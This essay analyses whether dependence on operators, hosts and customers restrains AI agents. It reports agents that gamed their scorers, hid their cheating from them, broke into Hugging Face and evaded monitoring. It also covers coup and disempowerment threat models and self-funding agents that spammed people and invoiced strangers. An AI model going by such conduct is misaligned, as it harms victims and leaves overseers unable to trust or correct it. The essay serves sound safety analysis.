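Identity checks would help with this. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify who their foreign customers are. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, companies would have to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and look into anyone who owned at least a quarter of a customer. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of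 AI laws and proposals, lists the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The rule would not have covered American customers. It would have identified the person or firm behind an account, but a host would not have learned from it what an agent was doing. It might therefore give an operator more to lose without giving the agent anything to lose.

Some companies sell "agentic wallets", which let a program hold and spend cryptocurrency without asking anyone, and claim that an agent with a wallet can earn, spend and survive on its own. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies combine, calls this a misconception. It distinguishes between *intelligence autonomy*, the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, and *execution autonomy*, resistance to tampering and shutdown. Many agents already have a good deal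 of intelligence autonomy. A wallet adds neither kind, because it doesn't make the agent smarter and the people who run its model and servers can still switch them off. It does add automation, since the agent can pay for things without waiting for approval, but ordinary payment systems can offer that too.

The argument seems right about any agent that depends on one host. Qu and colleagues agree that even if an agent could earn enough to pay its own way, it would stop if its only host shut it down. But money can buy service from more than one host, and an agent able to run on many of them still needs a host but loses little when one refuses it. Allen and colleagues themselves list unstoppable agents among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency and decentralised systems, and they want more research into which of these dangers are realistic.

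### The intrusion into Hugging Face

An agent that could not go elsewhere might still misbehave if nobody noticed in time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, set the tasks and supplied the computers, so the agents depended on it almost completely. It also had every right to stop them.

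*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best independent account. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days working at OpenAI and took no payment for it. OpenAI could remove unpublished information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

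On 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. It intended them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks, and to get a passing score anyway, they looked there for clues about how the scoring worked.

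OpenAI's account gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5–8 July | Security staff respond to an outage that agents caused, repair the service, and the tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
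| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI therefore took eight days from the first break-in to notice evidence that led it to the culprits. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had earlier failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says that the people leading the response in early July did not know about the message board or its significance. It already had automated monitors that read a model's recorded reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate in hindsight, after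 improving the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

Hugging Face noticed the attack sooner but did not know whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It therefore could not complain to OpenAI, which could have cut off the agents but did not know what they had done. In a small town the victim usually knows the roofer's name, but only seven of the 30 AI agents that Staufer and colleagues examined came with stable published details that a website could use to verify them.

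The delay also meant that OpenAI had little left to withhold. Many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. When the alert came a week later, OpenAI could still shut down other runs and lock away the model, but those coordinators had nothing left to lose. Their δ was close to zero, like that of a roofer who retires before the slates begin to slide.

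### What the agents seemed to care about

It is also unclear whether the agents wanted to keep running. Some took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their tasks, because the results might help the others. Recruiting agents looked for participants that had little of their budget left, and some experiments ended with an agent crashing or quitting its own run. A person who needs food normally wants to go on eating, but an agent that needs computing power to do anything may value it only as a means to finish a task, or may not value its own continuation at all. So although an agent needs computing power for everything it does, it may be less dependent on it, in Emerson's sense, than it seems.

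The agents did respond to the prospect of being caught by the automated scorer. They wrongly believed that it would read the record of their actions and reject a solution they had obtained by cheating. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in altering their own records. In the cases the investigators saw, whenever agents gave a reason for this, it was to fool the scorer, not people. So the threat of losing a passing score did influence them, but mainly by making them try to hide the cheating. People who cheat and fear exposure may also put more work into concealment than into doing the job honestly.

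Some agents refused to join. In the reasoning that OpenAI published, one called the attack "clearly unethical" and another said it was hacking that they should not do. Neither gave the loss of computing power as a reason. OpenAI chose these few examples, but they look more like conscience than fear of being cut off by a supplier. Most of the tens of thousands of agents also stayed out of the attack, though probably because they never found the message board. Of the 533 agents active on it when the attack accelerated, more than 90% quickly joined in.

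The incident does not show that agents working for customers would behave this way, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. In a later test, it found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could reduce attempts to compromise computer systems more than a hundredfold. But the agents depended on OpenAI just as much without those safeguards, and that dependence did not stop them.

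### The pauses

Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it withheld what the agents needed. It quarantined the weights of the model that drove most of the attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also stopped its most advanced models from doing research work that could run code or use tools able to reach the internet, and assessed each kind of work before letting it resume. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back one large training run until 28 August.

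OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed training on 1 October after barring internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training 11 days after the pause began, and resumed internal use of the models at the same time.

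These pauses are good evidence that a developer can cut off its models and will sometimes do so even when it is expensive, since OpenAI says the work caused significant costs and delays. The pauses mainly affected OpenAI's own research, so they are weaker evidence that a developer would cut off agents whose owners pay for them.

The pauses are even weaker as evidence of restraint. A pause stops an agent while it lasts, but it restrains the agent only if the agent expects to lose something by misbehaving that it would otherwise keep. OpenAI stopped whole classes of work, whether or not a particular agent had done anything wrong, so an agent that behaved well lost as much as one that did not. The September incident also came after the first pause, although nothing suggests that the model involved knew about that pause or had any reason to care.

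OpenAI credits training for much of the improvement it reports in its models' behaviour. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, adding tempting targets that a model was not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July incident, went after those targets in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards, while the newer Astra never did. These results come from OpenAI's own simulation, but if they hold elsewhere, Astra's restraint is more like that of a roofer who does good work because he takes pride in it than that of one who fears losing customers.

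A newer rule ties withdrawal more closely to conduct. When a monitor raises a serious alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to Help Net Security, the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A town rarely has to devote resources to monitoring, because neighbours notice a good deal about one another without extra effort.

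The rule can work only on what the monitors detect. In October METR and Redwood reported that agents could have used one weakness in OpenAI's internal systems to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. Since July OpenAI has reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised acts by its agents. It presumably did not notice many of these acts when they happened.

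## Whom does an agent answer to if it needs only its operator?

OpenAI could stop its agents because it supplied everything they ran on. Most agents depend on their operators in much the same way. The furniture shop's delivery agent has a model, a server and an account with the couriers because the shop's owner signed up for them and pays the bills. If she is happy with its work, it keeps running, whatever the couriers think of it.

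The shop's driver needs the owner too, since she pays his wages. But he rents his flat from someone else, drinks with two of the couriers, and relies on his sister to collect his children from school. These people want different things from him, and few of them care whether the shop makes money. If the owner tells him to leave a broken wardrobe on a doorstep and forge the customer's signature, obeying her would risk his standing with everyone else.

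Suppose that if he refuses, the owner dismisses him with probability q, and that dismissal costs him b a month after counting what he could earn elsewhere. If he obeys, the other people he relies on find out with probability d, and losing their help costs him o a month. Leaving his conscience aside, he does better to refuse if

**d · o > q · b.**

Suppose dismissal would cost him £300 a month, losing everyone else's help would cost him the equivalent of £1,000, and the owner sacks half the people who refuse her. He then does better to refuse if the chance of discovery is above 15%. If jobs are so scarce that dismissal would cost him £1,500 a month, he does better to refuse only if the chance is above 75%.

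For an agent that needs only its operator, o is zero, so no chance of discovery is high enough to restrain it. A camera on every doorstep would not change this, because the people watching supply nothing the agent needs. They could only complain to the owner or take her to court.

In *Anti-Dictator*, the sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie describes a tyrant's courtier, who is in nearly the same position as an agent that needs only its operator. A farmer or artisan under a tyrant only has to do what he is told. The courtier also has to anticipate what the tyrant wants and watch his gestures and glances, because he receives from the tyrant his "sustenance, one's power to act, one's body, one's very life". La Boétie considers the courtier less free than the farmer or artisan. He also observes that favourites killed many of the tyrants they served, since nobody was more exposed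 to a tyrant's whims. Complete dependence on one person therefore does not guarantee loyalty even to that person.

Besides its operator, an agent needs the model's developer and the host, which have reputations of their own to protect. But both deal with the operator's account and usually learn little about what the agent does with it.

### What the operator lends

An agent also relies on its operator for access to the legal and financial system. Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that an agent cannot own assets, make a binding agreement or be sued, and that everything it does ultimately depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. Putting the agent inside a shell company does not remove this dependence, because the company still has human directors or beneficiaries. The claim about assets is slightly too broad, since an agent with a cryptocurrency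 wallet can control money in practice, whoever legally owns it.

Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a small example. A human opened the accounts for an online business, provided a prepaid card with $100 on it, and left an AI to decide what to sell and at what price. The owner can tell the AI to stop with a file named STOP, but the AI says this works only because it chooses to obey. It says its real constraints are the card's limit and its narrow access keys. A dissatisfied customer can get a refund, but the human's business pays for it. The AI wrote the website, so nobody independent has confirmed any of this. Still, the arrangement is easy to set up, and it shows how an agent can depend heavily on one person and hardly at all on its customers.

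When an agent does serious harm, the victim also has to seek redress from the operator, because there is nothing to take from the agent. Xu remarks that nobody can shame an agent into compliance, or imprison or fine it in any meaningful way. Borrowed standing therefore gives the operator power over the agent and the law power over the operator, but it gives the victim no direct power over the agent.

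Xu regards the need for a human sponsor as a defect and proposes to remove it. Agents would create their own cryptographic identities, keep their own wallets, and deal with each other through *smart contracts*, programs that hold a payment and release it when the work meets set conditions. Records of past conduct would replace the sponsor's good name. If this worked, agents would no longer need the one party they now clearly depend on, and their honesty would depend on how much they had to lose from a bad record. Legal personality, with assets that a court could seize, would also give an agent something to lose, but it raises its own difficulties.

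### An honest operator with a misbehaving agent

Suppose the owner of the furniture shop is honest and has told her agent only to get deliveries out quickly. The agent learns that couriers carry medical supplies first and starts labeling wardrobes as hospital equipment. A courier opens one of the boxes and complains to the shop.

The owner needs the couriers, her customers, her bank and her neighbours, and she does not want any of them to think she is a liar. So she corrects the agent's instructions, takes away its access to the courier account, or replaces the agent. Here, her dependence on many people restrains the agent as its own dependence on them would have. Employers have long restrained careless or dishonest staff in this way, and this is the best reason to think that an agent's dependence on its operator alone might be harmless.

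This restraint works only if complaints reach the owner and she acts on them. Suppose couriers notice half of the false labels and can trace half of those to the shop, and the owner responds to four in five of the resulting complaints. She then deals with one false label in five. In the repeated game, that rate would deter a player with nowhere else to go, but not one with a fairly good outside option. An agent may not mind losing its place at all.

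The owner does not need to deter the agent, because she can change it. But she has to look for the cheating first, and she has little reason to when the false labels have made her deliveries faster. An agent that cheats other people on her behalf gives her much less reason to investigate than a driver who steals from the till. She may still notice if she runs one agent, but if she runs three hundred, she will probably hear only about the ones that cost her money. OpenAI also found out late about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even though it had full power over them.

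### A dishonest operator with an obedient agent

Suppose the owner wants the false labels. The agent does as it is told, keeps its story consistent, and tells no one. The agent has no technical fault, and better control by the operator would make matters worse.

The owner is still under restraint, since couriers may drop her and a court may fine her. But she has lost, or got rid of, staff who know what she is doing. A clerk asked to type the false labels would have had to weigh her own wages against what the couriers, her family and perhaps a judge would think of her, and might have refused, resigned or told someone.

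The more people a scheme needs, the more likely it is that one of them will refuse openly or report it, so replacing them with obedient agents removes a larger safeguard. Suppose each person in a fraud has a 5% chance of doing so in any year, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one does is about 40% with ten people and 92% with fifty, but only about 10% with two people and a set of obedient agents. Real employees do not decide independently, since they copy each other and fear the same boss, so ten people may be a weaker safeguard than this suggests, but a fraud that needs no accomplices has nobody who might refuse or report it.

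### Soldiers, clerks and the power of rulers

Political writers have long thought that rulers are restrained by their dependence on their subjects. La Boétie points out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he needs his subjects to spy on and beat one another for him. He argues that subjects can bring down a tyrant without attacking him if they stop supporting him.

La Boétie thinks a tyrant relies directly on only a few people. Five or six men have his ear and share in his plunder. Six hundred profit under them, and six thousand under those, until millions are tied to the tyrant through this chain. The check fails so often because the people best placed to withdraw their support gain the most by giving it, and each of them depends on the person above him.

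Hume made a similar argument in the eighteenth century, in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He says that because the governed are always stronger than their governors, government can rest only on opinion, meaning people's belief that a government serves their interest or has a right to rule. He concedes that the sultan of Egypt or the emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects like beasts, but even they had to lead their soldiers "like men, by their opinion". On Hume's argument, then, a ruler doesn't need popular consent, only the good opinion of the people who carry the weapons, and they may be few.

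Hume also explains why fear cannot replace opinion altogether. A tyrant can do little by his own strength, so people fear him only because they expect others to obey him. Hume's argument depends on every soldier having a mind of his own. If a ruler's guards were machines that did whatever he ordered, he could enforce his will without relying on anyone's opinion, and Hume's reason for thinking that all government rests on opinion would no longer hold.

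In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) turns the idea into advice for people who want to resist a government. He lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who obey, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All of them depend on cooperation. He says refusal thwarts a ruler in proportion to how many people and institutions refuse and how much the ruler depends on them. He adds that people without independent organisations can seldom refuse together, because the ruler can deal with them one at a time.

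AI would affect some of Sharp's six sources of power more than others. It could supply skills and knowledge directly, which would reduce the number of people a ruler needs. It could also help him punish people, by watching everyone and perhaps by controlling weapons. Replacing the people who run mines, power stations and farms would take longer. Authority is even harder to create, but a ruler who can do without cooperation may not need much of it. A general strike by clerks would fail if the government no longer needed clerks to do its work.

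In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to seizures of power. Until now, anyone taking over a state has needed many people to help, or at least not to resist, but sufficiently advanced AI could do those people's work. The paper describes three ways this could become dangerous. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that leader personally rather than to the law or the institution. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that pass their tests and are then used throughout a government or an army. Or a few people could have sole access to systems that are exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think such a coup could succeed even in an established democracy, where soldiers and officials would now be likely to refuse to cooperate.

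The argument concerns systems more capable than today's, and much of it depends on how soon armies and ministries hand work over to them. Chips fail and machines need maintenance, so the usurper would still depend on engineers, but a few dozen engineers are easier to bribe or threaten than an army. A reader commenting below a copy of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong points out that a person who takes power this way also has to trust the AI, and could not easily use people to control it. That dependence protects the public only if the AI would refuse him.

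### "Many hands"

Some developers are trying to train such refusals into their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. It gives the same account of the danger: people who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply, and AI could make all of them unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that such power grabs have always required. Claude should refuse to help even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

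The company makes this an absolute rule only for flagrant attempts to seize an unprecedented and illegitimate degree of control over society. In other cases it relies on the model's judgement and suggests some questions to consider. Is the person gaining power by a fair process, such as winning an election, or by fraud and coercion? Will courts, elections and a free press still be able to check that power? Is it happening in the open?

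If refusals of this kind held, they could in some respects be a stronger check than human refusals. A tyrant whose clerk refuses can look for a more compliant one, but if one copy of a model refuses, the other copies probably will too. A model also has no children he can threaten and no pension he can take away. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* likens the passage to conscientious objection, a status that society usually reserves for beings with real moral commitments. It is uncertain whether a model has such commitments, but its refusal obstructs a coup either way.

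The sameness of the copies is also a weakness, because an argument or false story that persuades one copy that a coup is legitimate may persuade them all at once, whereas soldiers in an army have many different reasons to doubt an order. A would-be usurper can also switch to a model without the training. Anthropic states that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution, and that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes. A soldier who refuses can also desert, warn the newspapers or join the crowd, while Anthropic mostly wants a model that objects to stand aside, because it ranks support for appropriate human oversight above Claude's other ethical values.

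A more basic weakness is that a trained refusal is not a form of dependence. A soldier may refuse to shoot because his brother is in the square and because he will have to live in that town afterwards. His officers cannot remove these reasons by retraining him. A model's reasons for refusing come from its developer, who can change them. Anthropic expects to revise Claude's constitution in important ways, and Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is much too early to make it hard to amend. He is probably right, since a mistaken rule that nobody could correct would be dangerous too. But this makes the model's refusal only as reliable as the people it is supposed to check. An essay in Lawfare makes a related objection to the name "constitution", arguing that a constitution limits a ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, which Anthropic's document does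 not set out to do.

Trained refusal is therefore closer to conscience than to the fear of losing one's neighbours' support. Conscience has stopped some massacres, and there is no reason to dismiss it in a machine if it works. But when it fails, a public that relied on it has nothing to withhold from the agent, which needs only its operator.

### When people need the agent

So far the operator has been able to cut off the agent without losing much, but that changes as she comes to rely on it. By Emerson's equations, her dependence gives the agent power over her, even if the agent never threatens her or realizes that it could.

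Suppose the shop let its dispatcher go three years ago, and only the agent has since kept track of which couriers will carry a piano and which streets a lorry cannot enter. When the owner learns about the false labels, she works out that doing without the agent would cost her £40,000 in lost sales before she could replace it. The labels cost the couriers about £500 a week. Even if she cared about their losses as much as her own, the cheating could go on for eighty weeks before their losses exceeded the cost of stopping it. She has noticed the defection and can withhold what the agent needs, but she is no longer willing to do so.

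The quarry owner's workers put up with him for the same reason, but he knew they needed him and could take advantage of it. The shop's agent is protected without anybody intending it, and the protection grows by itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, sometimes before the machines are ready. As fewer people train as dispatchers, the owner finds it harder each year to replace her agent with a person. Another agent might do the job, but it may have the same faults if it uses the same model.

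OpenAI's pauses mainly delayed its own research. Pausing would be a much harder decision for an operator whose customers could not get their wages or medicines in the meantime.

Kulveit and colleagues raise a larger version of this problem, arguing that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because they cannot work without people. People visibly restrain institutions by voting, striking and boycotting, but the institutions' need for human work may matter more, and people overlook it because it has always been there. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people, who can pay for them because they work. If AI does the work, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and businesses will have less reason to make what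 workers want.

The same applies to governments, which have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, think this need encouraged states to become more responsive. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. In the repeated game, its outside option would have improved so much that it would lose little by treating them badly.

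Unlike a coup, this process can happen without anyone plotting it or any AI disobeying. Each firm replaces staff with AI because its competitors do, and the richer AI companies become, the more they can influence the laws that might have slowed them down. Meanwhile people would depend more and more on AI for income, services and even companionship. As people came to depend more on institutions and institutions less on them, the dependence would become one-sided.

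Kulveit and colleagues allow for a milder outcome, in which people lose their influence but stay comfortable because they own shares or receive payments from the state. In the worse outcome, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can no longer afford necessities. Which is likelier depends partly on whether votes would still protect people who were no longer economically important. Norway earns a lot from oil and still answers to its voters, which suggests that established institutions can outlast some of the government's need for its citizens that helped produce them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and pay taxes.

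*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios, and identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share. If progress stopped while firms and governments still needed most people's work, those people would keep much of their leverage over them. They would have less wherever machines had already replaced workers. Replacing soldiers, police and tax officials would reduce it more than their numbers suggest, because a government could still need millions of nurses without needing anyone who might refuse to fire on them.

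## Can an AI agent earn what it costs to run?

The owner of the furniture shop can stop her agent by not paying for its model and server. She couldn't do that if the agent could pay for them from its own earnings. The agent would still have to buy computing power from someone, but a company that rents out servers mostly cares whether the payment goes through.

Qu and colleagues call an agent in this position a *self-sovereign agent*. They define it as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, and that can plan, decide and act online without ongoing human involvement. They describe four levels of independence. At level 1, an agent can use tools, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts, computing power and money. At level 2, it controls its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs, but a host can still stop it by shutting down its server. At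 level 3, it can set up copies of itself with other hosts, so no single host can shut it down. At level 4, it can also change its own methods and code when a platform changes its rules or it loses a source of income.

They accept that no agent has reached level 4 but think one could soon. Most of the evidence so far concerns the much earlier step to level 2, where an agent stops needing a sponsor's money.

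### The break-even condition

An agent takes that step when it reaches *break-even*, which Qu and colleagues write as

**E(R) ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries).**

E(R) is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and the terms on the right are its costs over the same period. Inference means running the model to choose each step. Tools are paid software and data services, and cloud is the rent for servers and storage. Transactions are the fees for moving money, which the paper assumes will be cryptocurrency because an agent cannot easily open a bank account. Retries are the model calls and server time that the agent wastes on failed attempts.

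The condition is about averages, so an agent that meets it could still run out of money in a bad fortnight if it had no savings. But the agent could meet it by working in one narrow trade, and it could shut down during a slump.

An agent that breaks even may still have a sponsor. Qu and colleagues expect developers who build such agents for profit to want a share of the income. If a developer and an agent use the same wallet, the developer can hinder the agent by taking the money out.

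The paper's evidence that agents can earn money is thin, as it acknowledges. One developer reported that his agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 from them in a week. But in 2025 a leading agent, Manus, completed only 2.5% of projects to a professional standard on the Remote Labor Index, a test Mazeika and colleagues built to resemble real freelance work, including game development and architectural design. Agents have improved since, so that figure is a poor guide to what they can do now. Even a high score would show only that an agent could do the work once someone hired it.

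### Seven businesses without a customer

The agents in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) used newer models and had to find their own customers. In August 2026 Bottleneck Labs, a firm that experiments on AI agents, ran seven of them for 72 hours, each on a different leading model. Each agent had its own computer, an email address, $300 in a bank account and an account with the payments company Stripe. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

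The seven agents earned nothing. Together they sent 2,797 emails and bought advertisements that appeared 76 times. Eleven genuine visitors came, and none became a customer. The only payment was $5 that the agent running on Grok 4.5 sent to itself. Almost every agent put itself to sleep for most of the trial, one for more than 40 hours in a row. The agents' bank balances fell by a total of about $360, while inference cost about $2,800, so Bottleneck Labs must have paid for the inference separately.

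The agent running on Qwen 3.8 offered to check the quality of public software projects. It wrote some free reports and emailed them to the projects' owners until it reached its email provider's limit. It then bought a subscription from a second provider, which blocked it after 113 more emails. After that it used Stripe, which emails the customer whenever a seller issues an invoice. It sent 50 invoices for between $49 and $599, totaling $12,350, to people who had ordered nothing. Grok's agent, which was selling rewritten résumés to job seekers, got around its email limit in the same way and billed strangers for $81. In its recorded reasoning, Qwen's agent considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, and decided that it was legitimate because the recipients had already received a free report.

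The email providers met three of the four conditions for restraint. The agent needed their service, they noticed that it was sending too much, and they cut it off or limited it. They did not meet the fourth because the agent had an easy substitute, and then another. It kept going until recipients complained to Bottleneck Labs, which ended the run and cancelled every invoice. The firm restrained the agent much as the honest owner of the furniture shop would have.

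A trial in July had gone no better. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent that took over a working iPhone app with 61 users. It had $350, 24 hours and unlimited use of the model, and its prompt was "Grow this business as much as possible, now." It finished with 66 users and no new revenue. Bot checks blocked it from sites where it tried to post, and login errors kept it from advertising. So it spent $99.50 on a service that supplies app testers and set up the campaign to reward them for buying the app, which would have made the business look healthier than it was. It also sent many unwanted emails to people who had signed up to try the app. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, finally making the app free. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, of which nearly $350 presumably went on inference.

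### What a day of running costs

Inference in the August trial cost about $133 per agent per day, assuming all seven agents ran for the full three days. The real figure was probably somewhat higher, because Bottleneck Labs stopped two of the runs early when it learned of the invoices. Since the agents slept for most of the time, an hour of work cost far more than an average hour.

Some agents cost much less. Qu and colleagues cite the developer MiniMax, which reports running costs of about $1 an hour, or $24 a day, in some configurations. An agent that did odd jobs at $20 each would need an average of 1.2 paid jobs a day to cover that, and nearly seven to cover $133. If customers accepted only 2.5% of its work, it would have to attempt 48 jobs a day to earn the $24. A typical $20 job is probably easier than designing a building, so customers might accept more of the agent's work, but it would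 still have to find them. The 2,000 blog posts, if their developer's figure is right, brought in about $29 a day, which would cover the $24 but fall far short of $133.

An agent that cannot earn this much needs somebody to keep paying for it, and whoever pays can stop it. For now, agents' poor record in business keeps them dependent on sponsors. This may not last, because agents could become more skilled and the price of running them is falling quickly. If running an agent cost $5 a day, one $20 job every four days would be enough.

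### The agents of iLands

The platform iLands, which opened to the public on 27 July 2026, has tried something closer to a working economy, with far more agents. Users create agents with a name, a personality and a purpose, and the agents run on models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. According to iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* (2026), about 77,500 agents were active in October.

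Each agent has a balance of *tokens*, which on iLands are credits for computing, and everything it does uses some. The platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, explains the system in a statement posted by Smith (2026), a journalist whom several of the agents had emailed. A thousand tokens are worth roughly a dollar of computing. A new agent receives between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens, and the average agent uses about 230 a day. When the balance reaches zero, the agent enters a "Deep Rest" from which new tokens can revive it.

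By this arithmetic, an average agent costs about 23 cents a day, and one $20 job would keep it going for nearly three months. But Tang also says the company is covering a lot of the cost, so the agents may cost more to run than they pay. The figure is low partly because most agents do little in a day. One that worked as hard as Bottleneck Labs' agents would spend its starting balance very quickly.

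In August some of the agents began writing to strangers to ask for work, and by mid-September the emails were arriving in large numbers. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists services including checking an article's facts for $20, describing surveillance footage, and explaining what an AI agent is. One agent offered a news story about how almost nobody was buying what AI agents were selling. Another, called Yun, wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20, according to Infobae's *Agentes de inteligencia artificial vinculados a iLands mandan correos e intentan cobrar* (2026).

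The agents often targeted researchers. *Nature* reported on the emails on 25 September, and Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) retells that report. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies whether AI could be conscious, received more than 50 messages in a week. The statistician Adrian Barnett declined to give an agent sensitive data about papers that might be fraudulent, because he did not know where the data would end up. An agent offered the AI researcher Toby Walsh a portrait for $20 and told him the money was vital to its survival. Lijin Chen, a co-founder of iLands, said she knew of no scientist who had agreed to work with one of the agents.

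A few agents did find buyers. One named Pip emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge and Google DeepMind, saying that it wanted small paid jobs and had enough to run for about two and a half months. Shevlin posted the email online. According to the Greek business site Newmoney, which relies on iLands for this part of the story, one reader then paid Pip $20 for a job and another paid it $50 to describe what being an AI agent is like. At the average rate of spending, $70 would last about ten months, so Pip may well have earned more than it cost to run at the platform's prices. But its customers seem to have paid for the novelty, which tens of thousands of other agents could not all offer.

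Most of the money comes from the agents' owners. Tang told *Nature* that users buy about 80% of the tokens, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Agents may have earned some of the remaining 20%, though part of it could be the free tokens that every new agent receives. Like the delivery agent at the furniture shop, an iLands agent therefore depends mainly on one person.

Tang apologised to Sebo and said that the company had found no instruction from the platform and no human behind the emails. That may be true, but the company did give the agents a shrinking balance, a way to earn and access to email. It has since added an unsubscribe link. The people who complained could withhold nothing from the agents except money they had never meant to pay, and they got the link only because the company cares about its reputation.

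### Automaton and Running Unattended

Other projects try to run agents without a sponsor from the start. In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced Automaton, open-source software for agents that pay for their own computing in cryptocurrency. Wen's definition of such an agent includes the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to an article on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, more than 18,000 agents registered within days, and speculators briefly pushed the total value of a token named after the project above $11 million. Neither number is evidence that any agent earned more from sales than it cost to run.

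Speculation could still cover an agent's running costs. Qu and colleagues note that most earlier agents with their own wallets have relied on issuing *meme coins*, cryptocurrencies that people buy mainly because they are popular. Such an agent depends on people who hope the price will rise, and they may not mind if the agent cheats somebody else.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to Wen's plan, according to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402*. He thinks adding distance and delay between an AI's actions and a human's chance to correct them is bad for the world. He also doubts that the agents are sovereign, because large, centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic control the models they run on.

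His doubt about sovereignty holds only for agents on closed models. The objection about distance also applies to agents on open-weight models, and the August trial illustrates it. When strangers complained about the invoices, Bottleneck Labs was there to read the complaints and stop the agent. If an agent funded itself and its creator had lost interest, the same complaints might reach nobody who could act on them.

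Running Unattended, the online business that a human set up with a $100 card, operates under stricter rules. Its AI has 60 days to bring in $10,000, and may not use spam, fake reviews or dishonest design, or pretend that a human is in charge. It sells a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. By the end of the second day, it had attracted 24 visitors and sold nothing. It had also spent nothing, so the owner evidently pays for the model separately. Two days is too short to judge a business, but the AI mentions in its log that another AI selling similar kits still reported no revenue after about 200 days.

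### Survival pressure and the instruction to earn

Adam Smith's dealer treated people well because he needed their business, but several agents that needed paying customers sent spam, and two sent bills for work that nobody had ordered. If they did this because they had to earn to keep running, self-funding agents will tend to behave worse than sponsored ones. Alternatively, they may have done it because somebody had told them to make money, in which case a sponsored agent with a greedy operator is just as dangerous.

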